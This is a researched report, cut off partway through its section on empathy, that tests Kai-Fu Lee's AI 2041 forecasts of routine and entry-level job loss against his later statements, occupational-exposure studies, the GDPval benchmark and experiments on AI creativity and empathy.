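# "The Job Savior" in AI 2041: its job-loss forecasts and the evidence since generative AI

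## What the book predicted, and how Lee has revised it

*AI 2041: Ten Visions for Our Future* is a book about how artificial intelligence might change daily life over two decades. It came out in September 2021 and contains ten short stories, each with an essay on the technology behind it. Chen Qiufan, a Chinese science fiction writer known for the novel *Waste Tide*, wrote the stories. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who headed Google China from 2005 to 2009 and then founded the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures, wrote the essays. In a summary also titled *AI 2041*, Lee called the format "scientific fiction" because the stories rely on technology he thought likely to be feasible within twenty years.

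In his essay on "The Job Savior", the book's eighth story, Lee predicts that AI will displace routine and entry-level jobs first, in offices as well as in warehouses and factories. He expects jobs that need creativity, empathy or dexterity to be safer, even in 2041. The forecast still has fifteen years to run, so evidence from the first five can help assess the order and direction of change but not the final outcome.

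In this report, routine work means repeated tasks with a clear goal and either known rules or plentiful data. Displacement is the loss of paid work because AI does it instead. AI's ability to do a task leads to displacement only if an employer adopts the system and then cuts the job or leaves it unfilled. Augmentation means that AI helps a worker who keeps the job. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content on request, and a large language model is a generative AI system trained to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on these models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fourteen months after the book appeared.

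Lee has a financial stake in automation. Parsons (2021) reported in *Twenty Years From Now* that Lee told a Computer History Museum event in October 2021 that 80% of the AI companies Sinovation backs market themselves mainly on replacing people. In 2023 he also founded an AI company, 01.AI. An investor like Lee sees early which jobs startups are trying to automate, but also gains when customers believe the startups will succeed.

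### The story

Chen's story takes place in San Francisco, where a new industry finds work for people whom AI has displaced. In *Kai-Fu Lee*, a 2022 episode of his podcast, Microsoft president Brad Smith asked Lee what the story's "job reallocators" do. Lee replied that he and Chen had imagined occupations disappearing one category at a time, such as entry-level accountants and then paralegals. Each wave causes mass unemployment in one occupation, so the government funds reallocators. They ask a company how many people it will lay off each month, then look for a new job that suits each person's aptitude and interests, and provide training if necessary.

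Reviews confirm this outline and add the politics. Wolfe (2022), in *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041*, writes that the main character works for an "occupation restoration company" after an experiment in guaranteed income has failed. Hernandez, in a much more hostile review, *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, writes that the government repeals universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, after it leads to mass depression and drug addiction. Hernandez also reports that the story's answer to the shortage of work is fake jobs in the metaverse, a shared virtual world. Wolfe leaves out the fake jobs, as does the plot summary in 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk*, which mentions only placement agencies and retraining. The fake jobs matter for Lee's forecast because a reallocator can only succeed if there are enough real jobs to move people into, and Chen's plot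 leaves open the possibility that there aren't.

### Why routine work goes first

Lee's argument starts from what AI did well in 2021. Each system learned to solve one problem at a time. A person gave it a numerical goal, called an objective function, such as increasing the minutes people spent on a website or reducing misdiagnoses. The system then searched a large body of data for patterns that helped it reach that goal. Lee told Smith that, given a single domain and a lot of relevant data, AI "will beat humans every single time and by far".

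The commentary uses underwriting as its example. Lee and Chen write that a human underwriter looks at a handful of measures, such as income and net worth, while an algorithm can process thousands of variables within milliseconds, including purchases and health records, and make a far more accurate assessment.

Once software can do a task, running it again costs almost nothing, so a company that wants to stay competitive has to automate. Lee made this argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an interview about his previous book, *AI Superpowers*. Routine jobs consist largely of such tasks, so they go first, starting with bookkeeping, data entry and telemarketing in the office and extending to increasingly complex manual work as robots improve. Lee pairs "routine" with "entry-level" throughout, presumably because beginners get the most repetitive work.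 But entry-level jobs can be varied and senior jobs can be monotonous, so a forecast about routine jobs is not the same as a forecast about entry-level jobs.

What remains for people depends on three limits that AI "will likely still struggle to master even in 2041".

Lee uses "creativity" to mean much more than art. It includes choosing goals, planning strategically, thinking across domains and applying common sense. His reason follows from the first step of the argument, because a system that needs a human to supply its objective cannot decide which goals are worth pursuing.

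Lee makes two separate claims about empathy. The first is that AI has no feelings and therefore cannot make another person feel understood and cared for. The second is that people will not feel comfortable with a robot in situations that call for care, even if the technology improves. A chatbot that comforts people convincingly would be evidence against the first claim, but not necessarily against the second.

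Dexterity means complex physical work that takes precise hand-eye coordination, especially in cluttered or unfamiliar places. Lee was least firm about this one. He told Smith that AI would "chip away" at dexterity but not master it within twenty years. He was firmer about programming a machine to feel, saying, "We don't even know where to begin."

From the first two limits Lee and Chen derive four types of job.

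| Type of job | Lee's example | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| Routine and asocial | Telemarketers, insurance adjusters | AI takes over the whole job |
| Routine and social | Teachers | AI grades and drills; the teacher mentors and coaches |
| Creative and asocial | Scientists | AI tools amplify the scientist, as in drug discovery |
| Creative and social | Executives whose work is mostly strategy | Humans "will shine" |

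The top row is displacement and the two middle rows are augmentation, but Lee did not always keep to that boundary. Customer service is routine and social, which should put it beside teaching, yet in an interview about the book that NAB Amplify quotes, he listed it with entry-level accounting and paralegal work among the jobs that AI would phase out. Augmentation also leaves open how many people keep their jobs, since a school where software does the grading might hire fewer teachers. For medicine, Lee told IEEE Spectrum that if AI makes the diagnosis and caregivers spend the time they save listening to patients, the health system will need more caregivers, perhaps with four years of training instead of ten.

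### What Lee made of GPT-3

Lee knew about large language models when he wrote these forecasts. He discusses GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, in the commentary on another story in the book, "Twin Sparrows", which is about AI tutors. In the excerpt in Barnes & Noble's *AI 2041*, he writes that GPT-3 makes many basic mistakes but that "we are seeing glimmers of intelligence", and that in twenty years a "GPT-23" might read every word ever written and build its own model of the world.

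Lee expected language models to grow enormously, but he did not expect that growth to bring creativity, strategic thinking or reasoning. He thought these abilities, along with emotions and consciousness, would take about a dozen more breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The field had produced one such breakthrough in over sixty years, and a dozen more in twenty seemed unlikely, so he did not believe that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human intelligence in every way, would arrive by 2041.

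Much depends on this reasoning, but it is rather weak because it extrapolates a rate from a single event and assumes that the missing abilities need many separate breakthroughs. If one method, given enough data and computing power, can supply several of those abilities, a slow rate of breakthroughs no longer protects the jobs that require them. The later paperback has a new foreword on ChatGPT, according to its publisher, Penguin.

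### Lee's remedies

Lee proposes three remedies, which he calls relearn, recalibrate and renaissance. Relearning means that governments and companies warn people in endangered occupations early and pay for them to learn what AI cannot master, which for Lee and Chen includes strategy, creativity, social skills and dexterity. Recalibrating means redesigning existing jobs around AI, so that a doctor relies on software for the diagnosis and becomes mainly a compassionate caregiver. Lee hopes the result will be a renaissance, in which people with more free time and better tools turn to art, science and one another. He prefers this programme to basic income. In an op-ed for The WorldPost, he argued that most displaced workers cannot foresee which professions will survive, and would use the money to move into another job that is about to vanish. Lee sees a similar problem with retraining. Parsons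 writes that at the October 2021 event, Lee feared workers would learn less routine jobs only to see AI take those as well. Robbins (2021), in *Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures*, judged that the book's solutions begin "specific and grounded" and then become fanciful.

### The claims that evidence can test

Some of Lee's forecasts have dates, in the book or in what he said while promoting it:

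- By 2041 AI and robots will long since have displaced warehouse pickers, and many construction workers too, as builders switch to prefabricated parts that robots make.
- Also within twenty years, AI and automation will replace most blue-collar work. In offices they will gradually displace entry-level routine jobs in every department, while professionals such as lawyers and journalists keep their jobs and get AI assistance. Lee (2021), in *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live*, an essay taken from the book, makes both claims.
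- In 2041 AI will probably still fall short in creativity, empathy and dexterity.
- Displacement will peak within 5 to 15 years of October 2021, so between late 2026 and 2036. Unemployment will level off after 20 to 25 years, and it will take 30 to 40 years for many more interesting jobs to appear. These three come from the event that Parsons reported.

The claim that routine and entry-level jobs will be lost first has no date, and early evidence can test it better than any of the others. The forecast of a peak is still almost untested, because its window opened only in October 2026. Lee did not attach odds to job losses in these statements. Robbins notes that Lee's introduction lists over 70 innovations with a better than 80 percent chance of arriving by 2041, but those are technologies, and a technology can arrive without employers cutting the jobs it could do.

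### Half of all jobs, or 40 percent

Lee's best-known forecasts are round percentages that he gave elsewhere, before the book came out. He has used nearly the same figure for both the share of jobs that AI could do and the share that people will lose.

Lee's 50% figure dates from 2017, when he told CNBC that AI "will probably replace 50% of human jobs"; he later set the period at ten years (Ma, 2024, *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*). That is a forecast of actual losses by 2027. In his WorldPost op-ed, he wrote more bluntly that, by his estimate, roughly half of all jobs "will disappear in the next decade". He was more careful with IEEE Spectrum, saying that about 50% of the world's jobs were "in danger". He thought their loss was inevitable, but whether it would take 15, 20 or 30 years was "debatable". The notes to Smith's podcast soften the 2017 forecast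 further, to the claim that half of all jobs "could be automated" within ten years.

In 2019 Lee predicted that AI could displace about 40% of jobs worldwide within 15 years, or by 2034, as Ganglani words it in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (2026). This forecast is milder than the one from 2017 because it gives a smaller share of jobs and a longer period, and uses the weaker verb "could".

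### What Lee has said since ChatGPT

In March 2024, at a conference in Hong Kong, the editor of *Fortune* asked Lee whether his forecast for 2027 still held. "It's actually uncannily accurate," he answered, according to Ma. Lee said that people had called him too aggressive but that everybody had believed in that pace since generative AI came out, which is evidence about opinion rather than job losses. As he first worded it, the forecast was that half of all human jobs would be gone by 2027, and nothing near that had happened by late 2026.

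He added that AI would probably eliminate white-collar jobs faster than blue-collar ones. The book had put both in danger, but it had promised office professionals assistance while most manual work went to machines, so the emphasis had moved. There were signs of this earlier. In Amanpour and Company's *Will a Robot Take Your Job?* (2021), an interview from the month of publication, he said that many factory jobs need a dexterity that is very hard to replace, and that laboratory technicians were easier to automate than people assumed. (Sinovation had invested in a company whose robot could run 120,000 COVID tests a day.)

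Lee's view of empathy changed too. In 2024 he said that AI could fake empathy, but that people would not accept the fake for at least the next 50 years. Granting that AI could imitate care somewhat weakened his 2021 claim about machines, while his 2021 claim about people became stronger and now extended decades past 2041.

By August 2026 Lee was giving career advice on this basis. Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) reports that, when launching a new book at Peking University, he told people to move towards fields with little data, open-ended work, physical jobs and, above all, human relationships. An assembly line is closed and standardised, so AI will outperform people there, whereas a plumber meets a different problem in every home. 澎湃新闻's *李开复：AI时代，人的优势在“右脑”，做出数据不能预测的事情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same event, says Lee expected such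 open-ended manual work to be relatively hard to replace for the next five to ten years, which means until 2036 at the latest. He did not say that robots would catch up then, but he no longer repeated the book's assurance about dexterity, which had extended to 2041.

At the same event he still denied that AI is creative, though in a narrower sense than before. He said AI is stronger in "left brain" functions but has no "right brain", his shorthand for empathy, taste, foresight and intuition. He argued that no AI model could have come up with the iPhone, the reusable rocket or ChatGPT, because no data suggested they were worth trying. These examples prove little, since people invented all three before today's models existed.

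Lee made his largest revision on December 2, 2026, in a recorded interview for a *Fortune* conference in Macau. He said 40% "would be a very conservative estimate" because language models and agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) had developed faster than he had predicted. Ganglani reports no new figure or deadline, which makes the revised forecast harder to test than the old one. The revision is also hard to reconcile with Lee's 2024 claim that his earlier forecast, that half of all jobs would disappear by 2027, was accurate. If that was right, 40% by 2034 was already far too low in 2024.

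Lee now considered "pretty much left brain things" most at risk, meaning analysis, brainstorming and strategy, together with a lot of execution. In 2021 he had named "creativity, strategic thinking, and analysis" as one of two categories of work that AI cannot do. The book used strategy-heavy executives as its model of the safe job and advised displaced workers to learn strategy. Anyone who took that advice has retrained for work that Lee now considers among the most at risk. He still saw a role for executives, but for a different reason. AI "can't take accountability", he said, so a company needs a human who directs its AI workers and answers for them to the board and the shareholders. That may protect very few people, since one person may direct a great many AI workers. He also proposed that governments tax the wealth AI creates and pass it on to displaced workers, but conceded that poor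 countries would have few AI tycoons to tax.

Lee's view of care work has hardly changed. He gave nurses and teachers as examples of lasting human work in 2021 and again in August 2026, when he added tour guides and salespeople who deal with clients face to face. He now gives trust as the reason, telling Beijing Daily and other media that people who have to entrust their safety or their children to someone will only ever choose a person.

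## Studies of which jobs language models could affect

Researchers can check Lee's predicted order of job displacement without waiting for jobs to disappear. They divide each occupation into tasks, judge which tasks AI could do or speed up substantially, and rank occupations by the share of tasks that qualify. This share is the occupation's exposure, and it includes tasks that nobody yet uses AI for. Research teams use different criteria to decide which tasks qualify, so it is safer to compare their rankings than their scores.

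### The ranking before language models

Lee's three limits closely resemble the three barriers to automation that Frey and Osborne (2013) named in *The Future of Employment*: creative intelligence, social intelligence, and perception and manipulation, meaning handling objects in cluttered or irregular surroundings.

The two Oxford researchers and a group of machine-learning experts first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a classifier on these labels and on nine job characteristics that reflect the barriers, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. The classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort cases, gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. From these probabilities, the researchers estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk, perhaps within a decade or two.

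Frey and Osborne rated recreational therapists least at risk and telemarketers most at risk. Most managers, teachers, health professionals, scientists and artists were at low risk, while most clerks, drivers and factory workers were at high risk. Paralegals were at high risk but lawyers were not, as in Lee's forecast eight years later. Risk fell steeply as wages and education rose.

This agreement gives Lee little independent support, because Frey and Osborne assumed that the three barriers would hold and chose the nine characteristics to match. Their ranking shows which jobs are safe if that assumption is right, but it is not evidence for the assumption itself.

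### Scoring tasks for language models

Ten years later, researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania repeated the exercise for language models in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). They used O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations through 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader work activities.

Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with access to OpenAI's best language model. Would the model cut the time for a task by at least half, at equal quality? Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Each task got one of three labels:

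- E0: the model does not save that much time, or it makes the result worse.
- E1: a chatbot alone saves at least half the time.
- E2: a chatbot alone does not, but software built on top of the model could, such as a program that searches a company's own documents. The authors also counted image generation here.

They used the labels to give each occupation three scores. The low estimate is the share of its tasks labeled E1, and the high estimate is the share labeled either E1 or E2. The middle score, E1 + 0.5 × E2, gives E2 tasks half weight because someone still has to build the software and put it to use.

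A job with ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0, has a low score of 3/10 = 0.3, a middle score of (3 + 0.5 × 4)/10 = 0.5 and a high score of (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7. A worker might still spend up to half the old time on each exposed task, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that AI can do 70% of the job.

The human raters were the authors and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew language models well but often didn't know the jobs. GPT-4 also rated the tasks and agreed with the humans about 81% of the time on E1. But both applied E1 to only about 15% of tasks, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time even if they had each chosen those tasks at random. The human and GPT-4 ratings correlate better on the middle and high scores, at about 0.6 and 0.65.

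On the middle score, about 80% of US workers are in occupations where at least 10% of tasks are exposed, and about 19% are in occupations where at least half are. The second figure depends heavily on the choice of score. In the human ratings, 3% of workers have more than half their tasks exposed on the low score, and up to 49% have half or more exposed on the high score. Raters in 2023 had to assume that the model could take in only 2,000 words and could not look up recent facts. Chatbots can now read much longer documents and search the web, so many tasks rated E2 then need no extra software today, and the high score is probably the better guide to 2026.

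### Writers above meat packers

Exposure rises with pay, the reverse of what Frey and Osborne found. It also rises with the preparation a job requires, but drops in the jobs that require the most. On the middle score, the share of workers with over half their tasks exposed is zero in jobs that take three months or less to learn, 34.5% in jobs that take two to four years, and 26% in jobs that take longer.

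On the human raters' middle score, writers and authors are among the most exposed occupations, at 82.5%, along with survey researchers, translators and public relations specialists. Poets, lyricists and creative writers are in the top five even on the low score. Thirty-four occupations have no exposed tasks, including dishwashers, stonemasons, tyre repairers and meat packers. Meat packing is highly routine, and Lee expected machines to take over most such work by 2041.

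Lee's prediction that AI would affect routine work first fits office work but not factory work, at least for language models. Eloundou and colleagues compared their exposure scores with older measures of how routine each job is. With the other measures held constant, jobs with more routine mental work had higher exposure, while jobs with more routine manual work had lower exposure.

The results for skills are also mixed. Jobs that depend on writing and programming are more exposed, while jobs that depend on science and critical thinking are less so. The second finding would fit Lee's view that scientists would gain assistants rather than rivals. But the human raters gave mathematicians 100% on the high score, and their instructions list applying theory to invent new technology as an example of an E1 task.

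The study provides almost no test of the claims about empathy and dexterity. Raters had to label any task that needs a high degree of human interaction E0, and to assume that the worker had no physical tools beyond those of an ordinary laptop user. Care work and manual work therefore score low largely by definition.

### Clerks still rank highest

The book's order gets more support from a 2025 index by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency. To build it, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (*Generative AI and Jobs*, 2025) asked 1,640 workers in Poland how far generative AI could automate tasks in their own occupational group. The survey covered 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed a large sample of the ratings, and a language model then used the adjusted ratings to score the tasks in the international classification of occupations. An occupation's score is the average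 of its tasks' scores, from 0 to 1.

Data entry clerks rank highest, at 0.70, followed by typists, bookkeeping clerks, and statistical, finance and insurance clerks. Most of the 13 occupations in the highest category are clerical.

| Occupation in the ILO index | Score | What Lee expected in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry clerks | 0.70 | Among the first to go |
| Contact centre salespersons | 0.61 | Among the first to go, as telemarketers |
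| Authors | 0.55 | Safer, if the work is creative |
| Journalists | 0.54 | Keep their jobs and get AI assistance |
| Valuers and loss assessors | 0.45 | AI takes over the job, as with insurance adjusters |
| Chief executives | 0.38 | Safe, if the work is mostly strategy |
| Lawyers | 0.36 | Keep their jobs and get AI assistance |
| Primary school teachers | 0.26 | Keep their jobs and do more mentoring |
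| Nurses | 0.25 | Lasting human work |

The top and bottom of the table match the book's forecasts well, but the middle does not. Authors and journalists rank above loss assessors, whose tasks vary a lot in exposure, presumably because some involve inspecting damage on site. Translators (0.59) and applications programmers (0.57) score nearly as high as the clerks, and financial analysts (0.62) are in the highest category with the clerks. Hand packers and shelf fillers, the closest matches for Lee's warehouse pickers, score only 0.20. That isn't evidence against his forecast, because he expected robots to replace the pickers and the index covers only generative AI.

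Visual artists, a category that includes painters and sculptors, score 0.21. They seem to be protected by working with their hands rather than by their creativity, since graphic designers, who do creative work on a screen, score 0.49.

Writers come near the top in one study and clerks in the other, probably partly because the raters answered different questions. Eloundou and colleagues asked about saving time, while the ILO team asked about automation. A novelist who drafts twice as fast with a chatbot counts as fully exposed under the first test, but someone still has to decide what the novel is about. A clerk's job of copying figures from one form to another includes less that still needs a person.

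The gap between clerks and specialists is narrowing, however. Clerical scores fell between the ILO's 2023 and 2025 indexes because two years of use had shown that tasks such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments, some of which had scored 0.9 in 2023, still needed a good deal of human effort. Scores for web developers, database specialists and some finance jobs rose as models became able to handle images, audio and video and to carry out tasks in several steps. The 2025 index describes the technology at the start of that year, so it misses almost two years of progress, much of it in programming and work with many steps.

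Even where the ILO's ranking supports Lee, its numbers are far smaller than his. Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the highest category. In rich countries, 34% of jobs have some exposure, compared with 11% in poor ones. Also in rich countries, 9.6% of employed women are in the highest category, compared with 3.5% of men, because more women do clerical work. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) uses the one-in-four estimate in its headline, which also says that the real risk is transformation, not replacement.

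### Separating help from replacement

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024) that about 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. The share is about 60% in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. They also tried to separate the jobs that AI would probably assist from those it might take over. The worldwide figure includes both groups, so it is not comparable to Lee's forecast that AI could displace 40% of jobs by 2034.

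Cazzaniga and colleagues define exposure as the overlap between what AI applications do and the human abilities a job requires, instead of counting tasks. They count an occupation as exposed if its overlap is above that of the median occupation. Because this cut-off is relative, "60% exposed" does not measure how much of anyone's work AI could do.

Their main addition is a second score, for complementarity. It is high when mistakes are serious, when the worker is responsible for other people, or when the job requires a lot of direct communication or long training. Judges and surgeons are highly exposed but score high on complementarity, so AI is more likely to assist them. Telemarketers are highly exposed and score low on it. In advanced economies, the 60% divides into 27% of jobs that AI would probably complement and 33% where replacement is more likely. The split is 16% and 24% in emerging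 markets, and 8% and 18% in low-income countries.

This adjustment moves the order back towards Lee's, in which professionals keep their jobs and routine office work goes first. Cazzaniga and colleagues likewise found that graduates are more exposed than other workers but also better placed to benefit. The second score, however, depends on a judgement about society. Courts may or may not keep human judges if software writes better rulings, and nobody can tell which from a list of the abilities a judge needs. Lee's claim that people will not accept machines as carers, and his more recent one that companies need somebody accountable, also depend on judgements about society.

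### Testing models on the work itself

All these rankings depend on somebody's opinion of what AI could do. *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, instead has models do tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work, and experts compared the models' output with a professional's without knowing which was which.

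In the first results, from September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time across 220 tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). OpenAI's updated results later put the top model at roughly 74%, and newer models have since improved on that. But EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026.

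The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that the models in the 2025 results did worst on plain text, where Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons and GPT-5 won 22%. Claude won 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on slides. This is some evidence against the expectation that writers will lose their jobs first, though some of the difference may be due to good layout, which a model can't show in plain text.

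GDPval makes high exposure scores for office work more credible, because it shows that models can produce much of what office professionals produce. It is less informative about whole jobs, because every task is self-contained and ends in something an expert can grade. The 44 occupations include social workers, for example, but a test like this can assess only their paperwork, not how they deal with a frightened family.

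### Why exposure cannot show displacement

Several decisions determine whether a capable model leads to job losses, starting with whether anyone uses it. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar studied how businesses used the company's most capable reasoning models. Weekly requests per active user grew 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Mokski and Sarkar found that use of these models tended to grow faster in the departments where GPT-5.6 had improved most on GDPval, but the correlation across 19 departments was only 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. With so few departments, a correlation that strong would turn up by chance about 15% of the time.

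Suppose a company does adopt the technology, and a ten-person team there spends half its hours on exposed tasks. If AI halves the time those tasks take, the team saves a quarter of its hours. The company could then get the same work from seven or eight people, or keep all ten and get a third more done. The choice depends mostly on whether customers want the extra work at the new price, which exposure scores don't measure.

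Bank tellers are the standard example of demand saving a job. Gmyrek and colleagues recall that cash machines took over much of the tellers' routine work but also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and needed more tellers for advice and complex services. The ILO authors do not treat this as a rule. They warn that even partial automation can reduce the number of workers an occupation needs, and that the tasks left over may make for a job nobody wants. (Tellers now score 0.58 in their index.)

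These studies also cannot test Lee's prediction that entry-level work would go first, because they give each occupation a single score. Accountants score 0.51 in the ILO index, whether they are trainees checking invoices or partners advising clients. The preparation levels in O\*NET do not solve this, since they describe how long it takes to enter an occupation, not how senior a worker is within it. To test the prediction, researchers need payroll or hiring records that separate workers by age or seniority.

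## Tests of AI's creativity, empathy and dexterity

Exposure studies provide little evidence about whether Lee's three limits are real. Experiments can test the limits directly, but AI can lack an ability in Lee's sense and still deliver what an employer or customer pays for. A publisher, for example, buys a manuscript regardless of whether a person or AI wrote it, though a parent who hires a nanny is paying partly for a human caregiver.

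### Better stories that resemble each other

Lee counted choosing goals and thinking across domains as part of creativity. Most creative workers are paid for something narrower and easier to test, such as producing a text or picture that suits a client's brief.

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an early experiment in 2024 as *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, another could get one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by about 8% and usefulness ratings, which included whether the story was worth publishing, by about 9%. Weaker writers gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

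The stories written with AI's ideas also resembled each other more than the unaided ones did. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, calls this a social dilemma, because each writer gains while the collection becomes less novel.

Other experiments have found the same narrowing. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled six experiments with 1,017 participants and found that ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse when people worked with AI, or 0.66 without one outlying result. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added roughly two to eight times more to the diversity of a collection than GPT-4's essays.

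Some of this sameness may come from how people set up the tools. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that varying the AI's persona can reduce it. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of AI agents, tasks and users.

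The similarity of AI-assisted texts gives human writers only limited protection, because someone who needs a single story or advertisement gets a slightly better one with AI's help, while the loss of variety affects everyone else. That loss matters more to a buyer who wants to stand out, such as a literary publisher.

### AI against trained writers

Doshi and Hauser did not recruit professional writers, so their experiment cannot show how AI compares with trained writers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) tested 28 writers from Master of Fine Arts programmes against three language models. The writers and models imitated the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, and judges compared the passages in pairs without knowing who or what wrote them.

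When the models worked only from a prompt, expert judges preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. The 131 lay judges preferred AI in both cases.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) appears to describe largely the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation, but it includes 516 general readers. When the AI had not been fine-tuned, these readers saw no clear difference in how well it and the human writers captured an author's style, but they preferred the quality of the AI's writing. They barely agreed with one another about which passages were better. The study reports a median cost of $81 per author for fine-tuning a model and generating the text, a small fraction of a professional writer's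 fee.

Experts and lay readers seem to want different things from a story. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) analysed 1,471 stories and the preferences of 101 readers. Most non-experts cared about readability and rich language, while most experts looked for the development of a theme, varied rhetoric and shifts of feeling. A company that sells light fiction or advertising copy has to please the non-experts, and prompting alone may be enough to do that.

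The contest favoured the machines in one respect, because it tested imitation and a system can train on everything an author wrote. The human writers also had to write in someone else's style. A novelist with a new voice has no body of work for a system to train on, so the result is stronger evidence about commissioned writing in an established style than about original literature.

### An algorithm built on AI's ideas

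Mathematics and computer science provide a better test of originality, because other researchers can check whether an idea is new and works. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. Given a set of towns and a list of possible cables between them, each with a price, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects every town. The paper addressed how fast a computer can find one as the list grows.

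An algorithm runs in linear time if doubling the list of cables roughly doubles the work. Computer scientists have known since 1995 how to find minimum spanning trees in linear time on average, using a method that makes random choices. For decades, nobody knew whether a deterministic algorithm, which makes no random choices, could do the same. Khanna, Putterman and Song presented one and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra). They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the paper that month in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

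Aaronson had taken a different view fourteen months earlier, when he wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Lee's 2021 table of jobs put scientists in the group that AI would amplify. Khanna and his coauthors kept their jobs, but in this case the ideas came from the AI and the scientists did much of the supporting work.

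### Can a system with a borrowed goal create?

Lee reasoned that AI cannot be creative because a human has to give it an objective. Language models are a good test of this argument, since most of their training uses one simple objective, predicting the next piece of text.

Suppose a model has read the start of a sentence and assigns probability *p* to the word that actually comes next. Its penalty is −log *p*, using the natural logarithm. If *p* is 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7, and if *p* is 0.01, it is about 4.6. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty across an enormous body of text.

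The formula contains nothing about arithmetic, law or plot, but a model that can add will predict the total on an invoice better than one that can't, and a model that can follow a proof will better predict its next line. One narrow goal can therefore produce skill in many domains if the data are broad enough. Lee's 2021 account of single-problem systems did not allow for this. Developers now add other forms of training, such as rewarding correct solutions, but humans choose those goals too. A system can evidently still produce original ideas about how to reach a goal that humans set, since GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for an algorithm that experts had failed to find for decades.

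Lee can reply that humans still choose the problem. They did for the spanning-tree result, but that choice took little taste because the problem was already famous. His 2026 examples, such as the iPhone, involve seeing that something is worth making before anyone has asked for it. The experiments above do not test that ability, which is hard to test because it can take years to find out whether a project was worth starting.

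However, the reply defends few people's jobs. An illustrator follows a client's brief, and a junior programmer works through a list of requested changes. Someone else sets their goals, just as a user sets the goal for an AI system. If choosing goals is the work left to humans, the person who writes the brief is much better protected than the person who carries it out.

### Comfort from a chatbot

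On empathy, Lee doubted both that machines could make people feel understood and that people would accept care from them. Experiments cannot settle whether AI feels anything, but researchers can compare its replies to patients' messages with the replies clinics pay staff to write.

For their 2023 paper *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum*, John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from Reddit that a verified physician had answered and put them to ChatGPT. Health professionals then judged both replies without knowing the source. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 45% of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with under 5% of the physicians'.

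The physicians were volunteers on an internet forum. Their replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's averaged 211, so length may explain some of the gap. The judges were also clinicians rather than the people who had asked the questions. Still, doctors in ordinary practice are short of time too, while a chatbot can add another paragraph of sympathy in almost no extra time.

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's kind replies help people get better. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to either four weeks with Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, or a waiting list. Among people with depression, symptom scores on a standard questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points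 on the waiting list. Users spent more than six hours with the chatbot on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

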